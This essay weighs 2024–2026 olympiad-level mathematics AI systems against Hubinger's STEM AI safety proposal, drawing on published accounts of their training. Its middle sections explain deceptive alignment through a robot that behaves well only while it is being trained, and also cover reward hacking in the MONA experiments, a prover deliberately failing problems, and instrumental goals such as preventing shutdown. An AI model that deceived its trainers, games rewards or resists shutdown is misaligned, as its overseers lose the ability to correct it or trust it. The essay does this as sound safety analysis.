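# Frontier mathematics AI of 2024–2026 compared with the STEM AI safety proposal

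## What does the STEM AI proposal require, and why?

STEM AI is a proposal for making a powerful AI system safe by limiting what it learns about. It comes from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) by Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Developers would train a system only on science, engineering or mathematics, so that it becomes very good at those subjects but never learns how people think. A system that cannot predict what people believe or overlook should have a hard time deceiving them.

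Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems for mathematics went from silver-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, to solving famous open problems. Whether any of these powerful systems came about in the way Hubinger had in mind depends on how developers trained them, so some terms need defining first.

### Networks, training and proofs

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and a procedure called gradient descent sets the parameters by changing them a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss on the training data. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger stresses that the loss is part of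 the training procedure and never enters the network. After training, the engineers know only that the network's behaviour scored well on the training data, not what computation produces it. Most of the safety argument below is about that computation.

A base model is a network trained to predict large amounts of text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. People wrote most of that text, so a model that predicts it well learns a great deal about people. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower task or dataset, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. It starts from the parameters that the earlier training produced and adjusts them.

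In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and the training procedure adjusts it toward those that earned a higher score, called the reward. Researchers divide the process into steps and episodes. For a system that proves theorems, a step might be one line of a proof and an episode one whole attempt at a problem. Standard reinforcement learning adds up the reward over the steps of an episode and ignores what happens in other episodes.

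Mathematicians normally write informal proofs, which mix prose with formulas and leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. A person or another language model has to judge whether such a proof is right. A formal proof spells out every step in an artificial language with exact rules, so that a computer can check it. One such language is Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct formal proofs and then checks them. For example, the complete Lean proof `theorem t : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl` states that two plus two is four and proves it with the term `rfl`, which works whenever both sides compute to the same value. Proofs of serious theorems run to thousands of lines, and people use many kinds of software to produce them. Lean's kernel, a small core program, then accepts or rejects each proof by applying the rules of the logic, however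 persuasive its style. Translating prose mathematics into Lean is slow work for people, and researchers now train models to do it, which they call autoformalization.

### What the developers would train, and what they would have to check

Hubinger compares eleven plans for building advanced AI using the machine learning methods of the time. STEM AI is the sixth, and he describes it as very simple. The developers train a model "purely on abstract science, engineering, and/or mathematics problems" and use transparency tools to ensure that it thinks only about that domain.

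The word "purely" rules out a model that learned from general text first and from mathematics afterwards. "Abstract problems" also seems narrower than "the scientific literature", since research papers come with authors, rivalries, acknowledgements and attempts to persuade the reader. Hubinger calls the permitted domain the model's sandbox. He means a limit on what the model thinks about, rather than an isolated machine as in computer security. A prover on a disconnected computer would still violate his requirement if its internal computations were about the people running it.

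Transparency tools are methods for working out what a network computes by looking inside it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger describes an image classifier in which researchers found a wheel detector and a window detector. The network labelled something a car when it had windows on top of wheels. The developers of a STEM AI would need to do much more than find one such component, because they would have to establish that something is absent from everything the network computes.

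Hubinger's essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) lists what an overseer would probably want to learn from such an inspection. The overseer would want to know which facts about the world go into the model's output, including facts the output does not reveal, what any internal search is looking for, and how the model would behave in situations that nobody can stage. One example is an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor at the time. A model could in principle behave well on every test and badly on that input, and no tester could produce the input to find out. Hubinger thought a model's knowledge of the world might be one of the easier things to extract, because inspectors could look for the parts of the network that share the most information with the outside world, but he still expected this to need major advances.

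Hubinger names no tool that could do the inspection for STEM AI itself. A reader of the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* complained that its references to transparency tools were "a bit vague", and the complaint seems fair. A laboratory could have followed the proposal's training instructions in 2020, but the inspection step was a placeholder for research that nobody had done, and to a large extent it had to be. Hubinger also asked whether a system trained this way could keep pace with other AI and whether it would be useful enough, though these questions concern competition and economics more than safety.

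### Why keep knowledge of people out

Hubinger refers readers to *Thoughts on Human Models* for the reasons to avoid modelling people. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the essay in 2019. A human model here is knowledge inside an AI system that lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or overlook. The essay's main argument is about checking a system's work.

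Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a very capable AI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its builders are not sure that it is safe, so they first run it on data from a fictional city, then on data from stranger fictional cities. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the builders should now trust the system with the real city depends on whether it models people. A design that looks good to the reviewers is decent evidence of a good design if the system does not model people. A system that does may have fitted its output to the reviewers' judgement, so its designs could look good to them without being good.

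To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that half of a system's transit designs are good and that reviewers approve every good one. If they also approve one bad design in ten, about 91 percent of the approved designs are good. If the system learns what reviewers look for and gets nine in ten of its bad designs approved, that share falls to about 53 percent, even though the reviewers are just as careful and the designs are no worse. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by studying past exam papers. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well they know the subject.

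The system without human models preserves an independent audit, a check on its output that it has neither learned to predict nor been trained to satisfy. The audit is never completely independent, because if reviewers reject a flawed design, the engineers fix the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a system whose only flaws are the ones that reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this, but they consider the pressure toward flaws that reviewers miss weaker here because it acts once per round of debugging, while a system that models its reviewers can apply the same pressure every time it compares outputs.

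The audit argument assumes neither a fault in the system nor a hidden goal, but the risk from bugs assumes an ordinary fault. Developers may have a sound theory of safe AI and still implement it incorrectly. Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example is an objective with its plus and minus signs swapped. A system that optimizes the wrong thing about puzzles is bad enough, but one that optimizes the wrong thing about human preferences could be far worse. A good psychological model of the people involved also makes it much easier to hide activity, find a loophole that a security team overlooked or persuade an operator. In Kumar and Garrabrant's view, a design that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. They add that a system with an accurate record of human values gives outsiders something to threaten.

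Kumar and Garrabrant have two further, more speculative worries. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, in which case running and deleting such models would be wrong in itself, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". And since people are agents, a system that predicts people well may come to contain agent-like parts with goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant call these "unexpected agents" and think that human modelling only slightly raises the chance that they appear. Hubinger relies on the same mechanism when he suggests that a model that represents agents is more likely to become agentic itself.

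The proposal also has a practical drawback. Most concrete safety methods of the period, such as debate between AI systems or learning a reward from human feedback, rely on people, so a developer who keeps people out cannot use them in their usual form. Kumar and Garrabrant think that some of the technical results might carry over if a purely algorithmic source of feedback replaced the human. They do not mention proof assistants as such a source, but they do give theorem proving as an example of a well-specified task that does not depend on people, and a proof checker is a very clear example of algorithmic feedback.

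They also acknowledge that information about people is hard to exclude, because any task contains traces of whoever set it. A description of a transit problem includes facts about the human passengers, and even a highly abstract puzzle carries some information about its designers. Olympiad problems are another example, though not one they give. Each has a solution short enough for a teenager to find in an hour or two, uses techniques that such contests favour, and was chosen by an examiner because it was difficult in an interesting way. A solver could exploit any of these facts. Since perfect ignorance of people is unattainable even in mathematics, the requirement has to be a matter of degree, and a set of contest problems reveals far less about people than a library does.

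### Aligned in the limit and aligned in practice

Hubinger judges each of his eleven plans by two safety criteria, and a plan can fail either one. Outer alignment means that people would be happy with a model that pursued the objective it was trained on. Inner alignment means that training produces a model that pursues that objective.

He thinks that STEM AI probably fails the first. The best possible solver of scientific problems would likely have convergent instrumental goals, which are aims that help with almost any other aim, such as continuing to run, gaining resources and preventing anyone from switching the system off. For example, more computing power helps to prove theorems, and an objective like "solve the problem" doesn't rule out acquiring it, even though people might want it for something else.

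How much this should count against the proposal is debatable. In the comments on *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger explains that by outer alignment he means alignment "at optimum", the behaviour of a model that does as well as is logically possible. Rohin Shah, who was reviewing the piece for an AI alignment newsletter, replied that optimal behaviour can be strange in ways that may never matter in practice. For almost any loss function, he argued, the optimal policy is arguably to tamper with the loss function so that it always reports a perfect score. Hardly any objective would be outer aligned by that standard. Although Hubinger calls STEM AI "not outer aligned", he thinks it might still be aligned overall if developers can stop the dangerous kind of optimization from arising in the networks they train.

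*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), is the standard account of what kind of optimization can arise inside a network. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and it may produce a network that is also an optimizer, with an objective of its own that happened to score well during training. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below").

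They worry most about deceptive alignment, which they illustrate with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its internal objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot runs for five episodes, and the engineers adjust it only after the first two. If it heads for B straight away, the engineers correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, the engineers leave it alone, and it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that understood its situation would therefore do what the engineers wanted until the adjustments stopped.

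According to Hubinger and colleagues, this can happen only if three conditions are met. The model's objective must extend across updates to its parameters. The model must understand that a process is selecting it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually. If any of these conditions is missing, the strategy makes no sense. For instance, a model that cares only about the present episode has no reason to hide a bad objective, so the bad behaviour appears during training, where engineers can correct it.

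Knowledge of people is not one of the three. The robot needs to know about the training process, which it could in principle do without knowing anything about human psychology. Keeping knowledge of people out of the model therefore limits how well it could deceive anyone, and perhaps how likely it is to become an agent, but does not by itself rule out a model that behaves well only during training. That may be why Hubinger added to the sandbox a requirement about optimization, for which he offers two options.

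One option, which he borrows from another of the eleven plans, microscope AI, is to prevent internal optimization altogether. In microscope AI, people train a network purely to predict, use transparency tools to extract what it has learned, and never let it act. He sees two difficulties with this. Prediction may be hard to separate from optimization, because a model that can identify an agent's best move is presumably doing some optimizing to find it. A model might also begin to optimize, and even become deceptive, before the tools detect it. Mathematics poses a more basic problem. Finding a proof means searching possible arguments for one that works, and it is hard to see how a network could become very good at that without learning to do some of the searching internally.

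The other option is to allow internal optimization provided that all of it is myopic, meaning that it concerns only the present step or episode and disregards later consequences. In reinforcement learning the difference comes down to one number. An ordinary learner picks the action that maximizes the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ the next one and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Setting γ to zero leaves r₁ alone, and the learner has nothing to gain from arranging the future.

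Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later tested this in *MONA*. They had a language model write test cases for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, good-quality tests. When the training was myopic, so that the first step earned no reward for making the second easier, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. Farquhar and colleagues also describe the method's limits. It does not prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step. It also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning supplies, so a model may still follow a longer plan that it learned elsewhere. To keep the learner useful, they usually add a score for how promising each action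 looks to an overseer, which gives the learner a reason to sway the overseer. If the overseer is a person, training a STEM AI this way would put human approval back into its training signal.

Myopic training is evidence that a model is myopic, but doesn't prove it. In a Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger makes this point about episodes, arguing that a network that has learned to value blue doors within an episode may well value those in other episodes too, once it discovers they exist. In his overview, he calls for "fully myopic" optimization without saying whether that applies to each step or each episode. For a prover, the episode seems the sensible choice, because the system should be able to plan fifty lines ahead within a proof, and deception becomes attractive only when a system cares about what happens after the current problem is over. Elsewhere in the overview, Hubinger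 allows that episode-level myopia can be enough, but warns that it could be considerably harder to verify.

He also acknowledges a problem that neither option obviously solves. A model that considers only things inside its sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. For example, if the best solution to an engineering problem is a control program that learns from whatever data it receives, that program will learn about whatever the data covers, including people, even though the STEM AI that wrote it considered only engineering. Hubinger notes that extending a safety guarantee from a model to what it creates is a problem for every plan of this type and a particularly bad one for STEM AI. He proposes no remedy and says it is "somewhat unclear" what the right approach to inner alignment would be.

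### Four conditions

The following four conditions are an interpretation of Hubinger's text, which does not provide a checklist. They include the two options for internal optimization as alternatives.

1. STEM-only training. Everything the model learns from consists of problems in science, engineering or mathematics. Earlier training counts, so a model fine-tuned from a general base model does not qualify, however much mathematics came afterwards.
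2. No models of people. The finished system has no substantial knowledge of what people believe, want, approve of or overlook. The faint traces that any human-made problem carries are unavoidable and do not count against it.
3. Transparency tools that confirm the model's thinking stays inside its domain. Good behaviour on tests is not a substitute, since the condition is about what the network computes.
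4. No internal optimization, or only myopic optimization.

Hubinger presents the absence of human models as the purpose of the restricted training, but developers could meet either condition without the other. Training that follows the restriction could still teach a model about people if human-written problems reveal more about their writers than the developers expected. Developers might also train on general text and then try to remove what the model had learned about people, which would break the rule about training but possibly still achieve its aim.

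The proposal does not name self-knowledge, which is what a system knows about itself, such as that it is an AI, who trains it and whether someone is testing it. Because this knowledge is not mathematics, it counts as thinking outside the domain and falls under the transparency condition. It matters because deceptive alignment has three requirements, one of which is that the model understands its own training. Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways a model could gain this understanding. A system that forecasts technology, for example, might receive data about current AI and work out its own situation from that. More advanced systems might infer it from the kinds of task they keep receiving. Hubinger and colleagues suggest limiting a model's access to such information but doubt how far developers can do so. A model that has seen only geometry problems would have very little to go on,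 unlike one that has read about AI training on the internet.

Each system, or each component where a system combines several models, can receive one of four verdicts on each condition. "Met" means that the makers' disclosures show that the condition holds. "Partly met" means that it holds for only some components or stages of training, or holds in a weaker form than Hubinger asked for. "Not met" means that the disclosures contradict it. "Not disclosed" means that the makers have not published enough to tell. Silence about a safety check falls under this verdict, since it doesn't prove that nobody carried one out. "Partly met" counts for less on the condition about models of people, because Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if modelling people is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all, and that developers should probably decide this when they first conceive the system.

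## Were AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof mathematics-only systems?

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two programs together reached that standard in July 2024. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem and AlphaProof solved three others. Each program combines networks trained on very different material. Some of the networks had processed only points and lines, while others were general-purpose language models. The programs still resemble STEM AI in that both work in formal languages and neither converses with users.

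### Geometry from random diagrams

The original AlphaGeometry comes closest to having learned from mathematics alone. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two parts that take turns. A symbolic engine, an ordinary program with fixed rules, derives every fact it can from a diagram. If those facts don't include the conclusion, a small language model proposes an extra point and the engine tries again.

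Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine cannot prove this using only the three given points. The language model then proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their corresponding angles are equal, which completes the proof. Geometers call a point like D an auxiliary construction. Infinitely many are possible, and a good one often makes an olympiad problem solvable.

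People supplied the engine's knowledge in a form anyone can read, and no part of the engine is learned. One half is a list of geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one", which Trinh and colleagues adopted from earlier researchers. The other half writes equalities between angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and solves them by elimination. For example, given a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e, it derives b = d.

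The language model had to be trained on proofs, but very few human geometry proofs exist in machine-checkable form, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. Their program sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises by combining simple constructions, and the engine derived what followed from each set. For each derived fact, another procedure worked backwards to find a minimal set of premises and steps that proved it, producing a theorem with a proof.

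Some proofs use auxiliary points that the theorem doesn't mention. In one example, the engine finds that the line HA is perpendicular to BC. The proof uses two further points, D and E, although neither is needed to draw HA or BC. Trinh and colleagues moved such points out of the premises and into the proof, so that a model trained to write the proof would learn to introduce them. The whole run used 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced 100 million distinct theorems, about 9 million of them with auxiliary constructions.

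Trinh and colleagues trained the language model from scratch on these strings only. It has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. Large general models have vocabularies of around 300,000. AlphaGeometry's tokens stand for things like points, geometric relations and numbers. No training example mentions a person, a computer or a test, so the model had no data from which to learn what a reviewer might overlook.

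The synthetic theorems still carry a few human traces, because people chose the engine's rules and the menu of constructions, which includes favourites of human geometers such as the centroid of a triangle. Trinh and colleagues think this menu explains why random sampling rediscovered some well-known theorems. These traces contain some information about what geometers find useful, but none about how to mislead them. Most of the synthetic theorems otherwise don't look human, since they lack the symmetry that people like.

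AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Its deduction engine alone solved 14, and adding suggestions from GPT-4 raised that to only 15. In olympiad geometry at that time, a tiny model trained on random diagrams was far better at suggesting constructions than a general language model trained on much of the internet.

Later results, though, suggest that the network mattered less than these numbers imply. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a decades-old algebraic technique combined with symbolic deduction solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry, with no neural network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random was enough to solve 25 of the 30, and that choosing them by hand-written rules solved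 28. AlphaGeometry is a clean example of mathematics-only training but not a very demanding one, because much of its ability lay in a program that people wrote, which left relatively little for the network to learn.

### A Gemini-based model joins the search

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues describe AlphaGeometry 2 in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). They extended the formal language to cover 88 percent of the olympiad's geometry problems since 2000, up from 66 percent, made the engine more than 300 times faster, and trained the system on about 300 million synthetic theorems. They still generated these theorems from random diagrams and deliberately avoided starting from human-made problems. The new system solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems, up from its predecessor's 27.

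They also replaced the small custom network with models built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. This did not necessarily end mathematics-only training, because engineers can use Gemini's architecture without using any of its learned parameters. Google DeepMind described the model in the 2024 competition system as "based on Gemini and trained from scratch" on synthetic geometry.

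Chervonyi and colleagues trained several models in three ways. They trained some from scratch in the geometry language, and others from scratch with a picture of the diagram as an additional input. For the rest, they took Gemini models already trained on mathematics in natural language and fine-tuned them on the synthetic theorems.

Chervonyi and colleagues took a 3.3-billion-parameter Gemini model trained on public mathematics datasets, fine-tuned it on geometry, and compared it with a model of the same size trained from scratch. The pretrained model had a lower loss at first, but the losses converged after about 200 billion tokens, and the two models did equally well on the olympiad problems. Writing the geometry data in English instead of the formal language also made no difference. But the pretrained model proposed slightly different constructions, so running both kinds of model side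 by side, with a shared store of proven facts, solved more problems than using either alone.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build STEM AI, since the advantage from pretraining disappeared completely. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of general text, because the pretrained model was itself a mathematics specialist. Chervonyi and colleagues also don't make clear whether that model had been trained on general text before mathematics. And the advantage could disappear only because the training data was practically unlimited. InternGeometry, a later language-model agent, suggests that pretraining still helps when data is limited. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it solved 44 of the same 50 problems after training on only 13,000 geometry examples, about 0.004 percent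 of AlphaGeometry 2's total.

AlphaGeometry 2 also uses general Gemini to translate problems from English into the geometry language. Chervonyi and colleagues gave Gemini a few dozen translated examples, then had it attempt each problem five times and merge the attempts. It succeeded on 33 of 44 problems. This step only restates the problem, and people did it by hand at the 2024 olympiad.

### What AlphaProof learned before it began to prove

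AlphaProof covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics, where AlphaGeometry's random-diagram method is hard to apply. Trinh and colleagues list what the method needs: a computer implementation of the domain's objects, a way to sample random premises, a strong symbolic engine, and a procedure that traces each conclusion back to its premises. Geometry already had most of these, but combinatorics, to take their example, had barely been formalized. AlphaProof's developers instead started with text that people had written.

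*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 3 billion parameters at the centre of AlphaProof. The encoder reads the current state of a Lean proof, the decoder suggests possible next steps, and a third part estimates how many steps remain.

Hubert and colleagues first trained the network as an ordinary language model, making roughly 50 passes over about 300 billion tokens of publicly available code and mathematical text. They excluded all Lean code from this corpus so that the network could not memorize formal proofs of the test problems.

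It learned Lean from Mathlib, a large collaborative library of formal mathematics. The developers extracted about 300,000 pairs from the library's human-written proofs, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic that the human author used there. A tactic is a small program that moves a proof forward. By imitating these choices the network picked up the syntax and some expert habits, along with a rough sense of how long proofs take. This stage was cheap, at about 10 TPU-days. (A TPU is Google's AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.)

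AlphaProof's network learned from a large body of human writing before its main training began. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported that AlphaProof teaches itself by trial and error "without human intervention", which fairly describes the main training but not the earlier stage.

### One small goal, step by step

Hubert and colleagues illustrate Lean with a very simple theorem: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. At the start of an attempt to prove it, the network would receive this text:

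```
⊢ ∀ (P Q : Prop), P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P
```

The symbol ⊢ marks what remains to be proved, ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". Prop is Lean's name for the type of logical statements. The network proposes six tactics at a time. Suppose that one of them is `intro P Q h`, which gives names to the two statements and assumes that both hold. Lean executes the tactic and returns a new state:

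```
P Q : Prop
h : P ∧ Q
⊢ Q ∧ P
```

The proof can now use everything above the last line. If the network next proposes `simp [h]`, Lean's command to simplify the goal using the assumption h, nothing remains to be proved and the attempt ends.

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so this proof scores −2. A different proof could follow `intro P Q h` with `constructor`, which splits the goal into two goals, Q and P, that each need one more tactic. This second proof uses four tactics but scores −3, because Hubert and colleagues count only the longest branch where a proof splits. They chose this rule to encourage the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The score does not depend on whether a person likes the proof or can follow it.

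For serious problems the first suggestion rarely works, so a tree search explores many sequences of tactics. Hubert and colleagues adapted it from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. At a proof state s, the search follows the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Q(s,a) is high when few steps seem to remain after the tactic. π(a|s) is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, and the constant τ adjusts how strongly that probability influences the search. N counts how often the search has tried a tactic, the sum runs over all the tactics at that state, and c(s) sets the overall weight on exploration. Each visit to a tactic shrinks its exploration bonus, so the search eventually tries neglected tactics. When a goal has split into parts, the search favours the part that looks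 hardest, because the proof fails unless every part succeeds.

In the main training, the system attempted millions of formal problems, trying to prove the statement about half the time and to disprove it otherwise. Lean checked the results. The developers discarded the failed attempts and trained the network on the successful ones to reproduce their tactics and predict how many steps remained. About 90% of the training data came from the system's own attempts, and 10% was still human proofs from Mathlib. This training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

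For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also uses test-time reinforcement learning. It assembles hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem, some simpler and some more general, and repeats its reinforcement learning on them and the original, which temporarily specializes the system in that problem. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past olympiad problems outside geometry. It solved 33 percent with two minutes of search on one chip and 44 percent with twelve hours. Test-time reinforcement learning, at an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, raised this to 58 percent.

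### The general models around the prover

AlphaProof needed a supply of formal problems, but people had written only a few thousand that its developers could use. The rest came from a translator the team made by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model. Experts first wrote Lean versions of about 2,500 problems and explained their reasoning for around 50 of them. Gemini imitated the explanations to produce more examples, and the translator then improved on its own output. The developers decided which translations to keep by having a low-powered version of AlphaProof try to prove each new one equivalent to an expert's.

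The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal ones, partly by producing several versions of each. This took roughly 100,000 TPU-days, more than the main training. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was correct 60 percent of the time. AlphaProof could still learn from mistranslated problems because each was a precise statement it could try to prove or disprove.

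Gemini also wrote many of the variants for test-time training. Its prompts drew on 791 examples of how to vary a problem using classic human strategies, such as simplifying, generalizing, looking for an analogy or suggesting an intermediate result. A conventional program produced other variants by systematically changing a problem's assumptions and goals.

At the 2024 olympiad a general model had a third role, proposing answers for AlphaProof to test. Four of the five problems outside geometry asked contestants to find something, such as all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and a Lean theorem has to state the answer before anyone can prove it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 percent for Problem 2, but only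 7 percent for Problem 6.

The published proofs show no sign of this step. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread that Eric Wieser opened in 2025, a reader wondered how the system could have guessed that (1, 1) is the only solution to Problem 2. The reader then found in the paper that Gemini had made the guess.

AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time training on each. Only five human contestants had solved Problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the translated version, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The conditions differed from those of the human contest, since contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours and experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand for the AI systems. The result was nonetheless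 the first medal-level performance by an AI system at the olympiad.

All three of AlphaProof's solutions started from a candidate answer generated by Gemini. By that count, 21 of the 28 points depended on a general model during the contest, and only the seven for geometry did not. The dependence may have been slight in places. For example, a simple program that tried small numbers could have found the pair (1, 1), although Gemini was used instead.

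### How much about people is in code and mathematics?

Whether the prover itself counts as a mathematics-only system depends mostly on the first 300 billion tokens it was trained on. Hubert and colleagues call them "code and mathematical text", but when discussing how they kept test problems out of the training data, they mention "a broad web corpus", which they concede might have included discussions of old competition problems. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a developer can filter the web for mathematics and code, but neither sounds like the collection of abstract problems Hubinger had in mind.

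Such a corpus probably contains information about people. Programmers write comments to explain their work to colleagues, and programs that handle passwords, medical records and online shopping encode assumptions about what people do. Textbook authors anticipate where a student will get confused. Game theory and the theory of voting are mathematics about people. Public code also includes the software that engineers use to train neural networks, so a model trained on enough of it could learn something about how such training works, which is relevant to self-knowledge. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting all of this.

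Still, 3 billion parameters is small for a language model, and later training taught the network a different task, reading a proof state and writing a short tactic, with Lean as the only check. The sample proofs in Hubert and colleagues' supplement suggest how far this training took the network from human habits. They are full of pointless parentheses, several use "and" as a variable name, and one includes a case for there being no real numbers in the middle of calculating an integral. A system that had learned to please human readers would probably not write proofs this way.

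Such proofs are good evidence that the reward did not encourage the network to appeal to people, but weaker evidence about what information it contains, because a network can retain information it doesn't need for its current task. Hubert and colleagues report no test of what information about people the prover contained, before or after the main training.

### The prover and its pipeline against the four conditions

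The systems differ most on the conditions about training data and human models. AlphaGeometry's language model meets both because all its training data was synthetic. The AlphaGeometry 2 models trained from scratch also meet both, but those that started from models specialized in mathematics may not, so the group is rated "partly met". AlphaProof's prover partly meets the training data condition because its material was mostly technical but included much more than problems. Its rating on human models is "not disclosed". The Gemini models in the surrounding pipeline fail both conditions because Gemini is a general language model.

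| Component | STEM-only training | No models of people | Transparency tools | No internal optimization, or only myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's language model | Met | Met | Not disclosed | Partly met |
| AlphaGeometry 2's construction models | Partly met | Partly met | Not disclosed | Partly met |
| AlphaProof's prover | Partly met | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly met |
| Gemini models for translation, variants and answers | Not met | Not met | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

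None of the makers reports looking inside the networks to confirm that they compute only mathematics. This omission matters least for the original AlphaGeometry, because its training data contained only mathematics. People can check its symbolic engine without special tools by reading the rules.

The condition about optimization is harder to judge. All these systems search for proofs, but much of the search happens in hand-written programs outside the networks. Chervonyi and colleagues measured how much this outside help matters. Of 26 problems that needed an auxiliary construction, their models solved two when each could make only its most likely suggestion, and nine with 32 suggestions but no search tree. The full system solved most. A network that searched well internally would presumably need less of this help.

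AlphaProof's training works against this separation because it teaches the network to immediately suggest steps that previously had to be found by search. By the end of training, the prover could solve about 30 percent of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps. Earlier versions solved fewer even with vastly more steps. Test scores cannot show whether the network just became better at guessing useful steps or learned to do some of the search itself.

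The training is myopic in the weaker sense that its objective ends with the current problem. AlphaGeometry's model learned to predict a fixed set of proofs, so its output could not affect what it trained on later. AlphaProof plans ahead within a proof, but its score covers only the current attempt. Its results do influence which problems it receives next, because a scheduling program favours statements that it solves only some of the time. A network with a goal concerning its future training could in principle exploit this by failing on purpose, but the score does not reward this. The verdict can be no stronger than "partly met", because this evidence concerns only the training and nobody has checked the networks themselves.

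If the prover alone were the product, its safety case could borrow a good deal from Hubinger's proposal. The safety case for the whole pipeline cannot rely on the system knowing nothing about people, because Gemini is part of it. Information from Gemini reaches the prover only through Lean statements, which are a narrow channel. But Gemini determined the exact wording of nearly every problem the prover trained on, and a developer who wanted firm guarantees would have to examine what else a general model could convey through 80 million problems. This is the reverse of Hubinger's worry that a sandboxed model would create others that think outside the sandbox, since here a model from outside helped create one that works mostly within it.

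Developers might find substitutes for some of Gemini's work. Conventional programs already wrote some of the variants, and they could propose candidate answers for some problems. The translator would be the hardest to replace. Without it, AlphaProof would have had about 3,500 hand-written problems for its main training instead of 80 million.

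## How were the language models that reached olympiad gold trained?

By 2025, general language models could read olympiad problems in English and write proofs in prose, so AI systems no longer needed the problems translated to do well. That July, OpenAI and Google each announced a score of 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal that year. A year later, several models got full marks. Most of these models can also write a cover letter or plan a holiday, so they clearly don't meet the condition of STEM-only training. It is much harder to find out how much extra mathematics they were trained on, and by what method.

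### The 2025 scores and who awarded them

OpenAI tested an experimental reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. Alexander Wei, who did most of the work, described the test conditions in an announcement that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced. The model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems, and Scientific American reports that only 26 of the 630 students did better.

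Google used a version of Gemini with Deep Think, a mode for harder problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it also solved five problems within the contest's time limit, whereas AlphaProof had needed days. Neither Google's model nor OpenAI's solved Problem 6. OpenAI's model used a great deal of computation on it and then returned "No answer".

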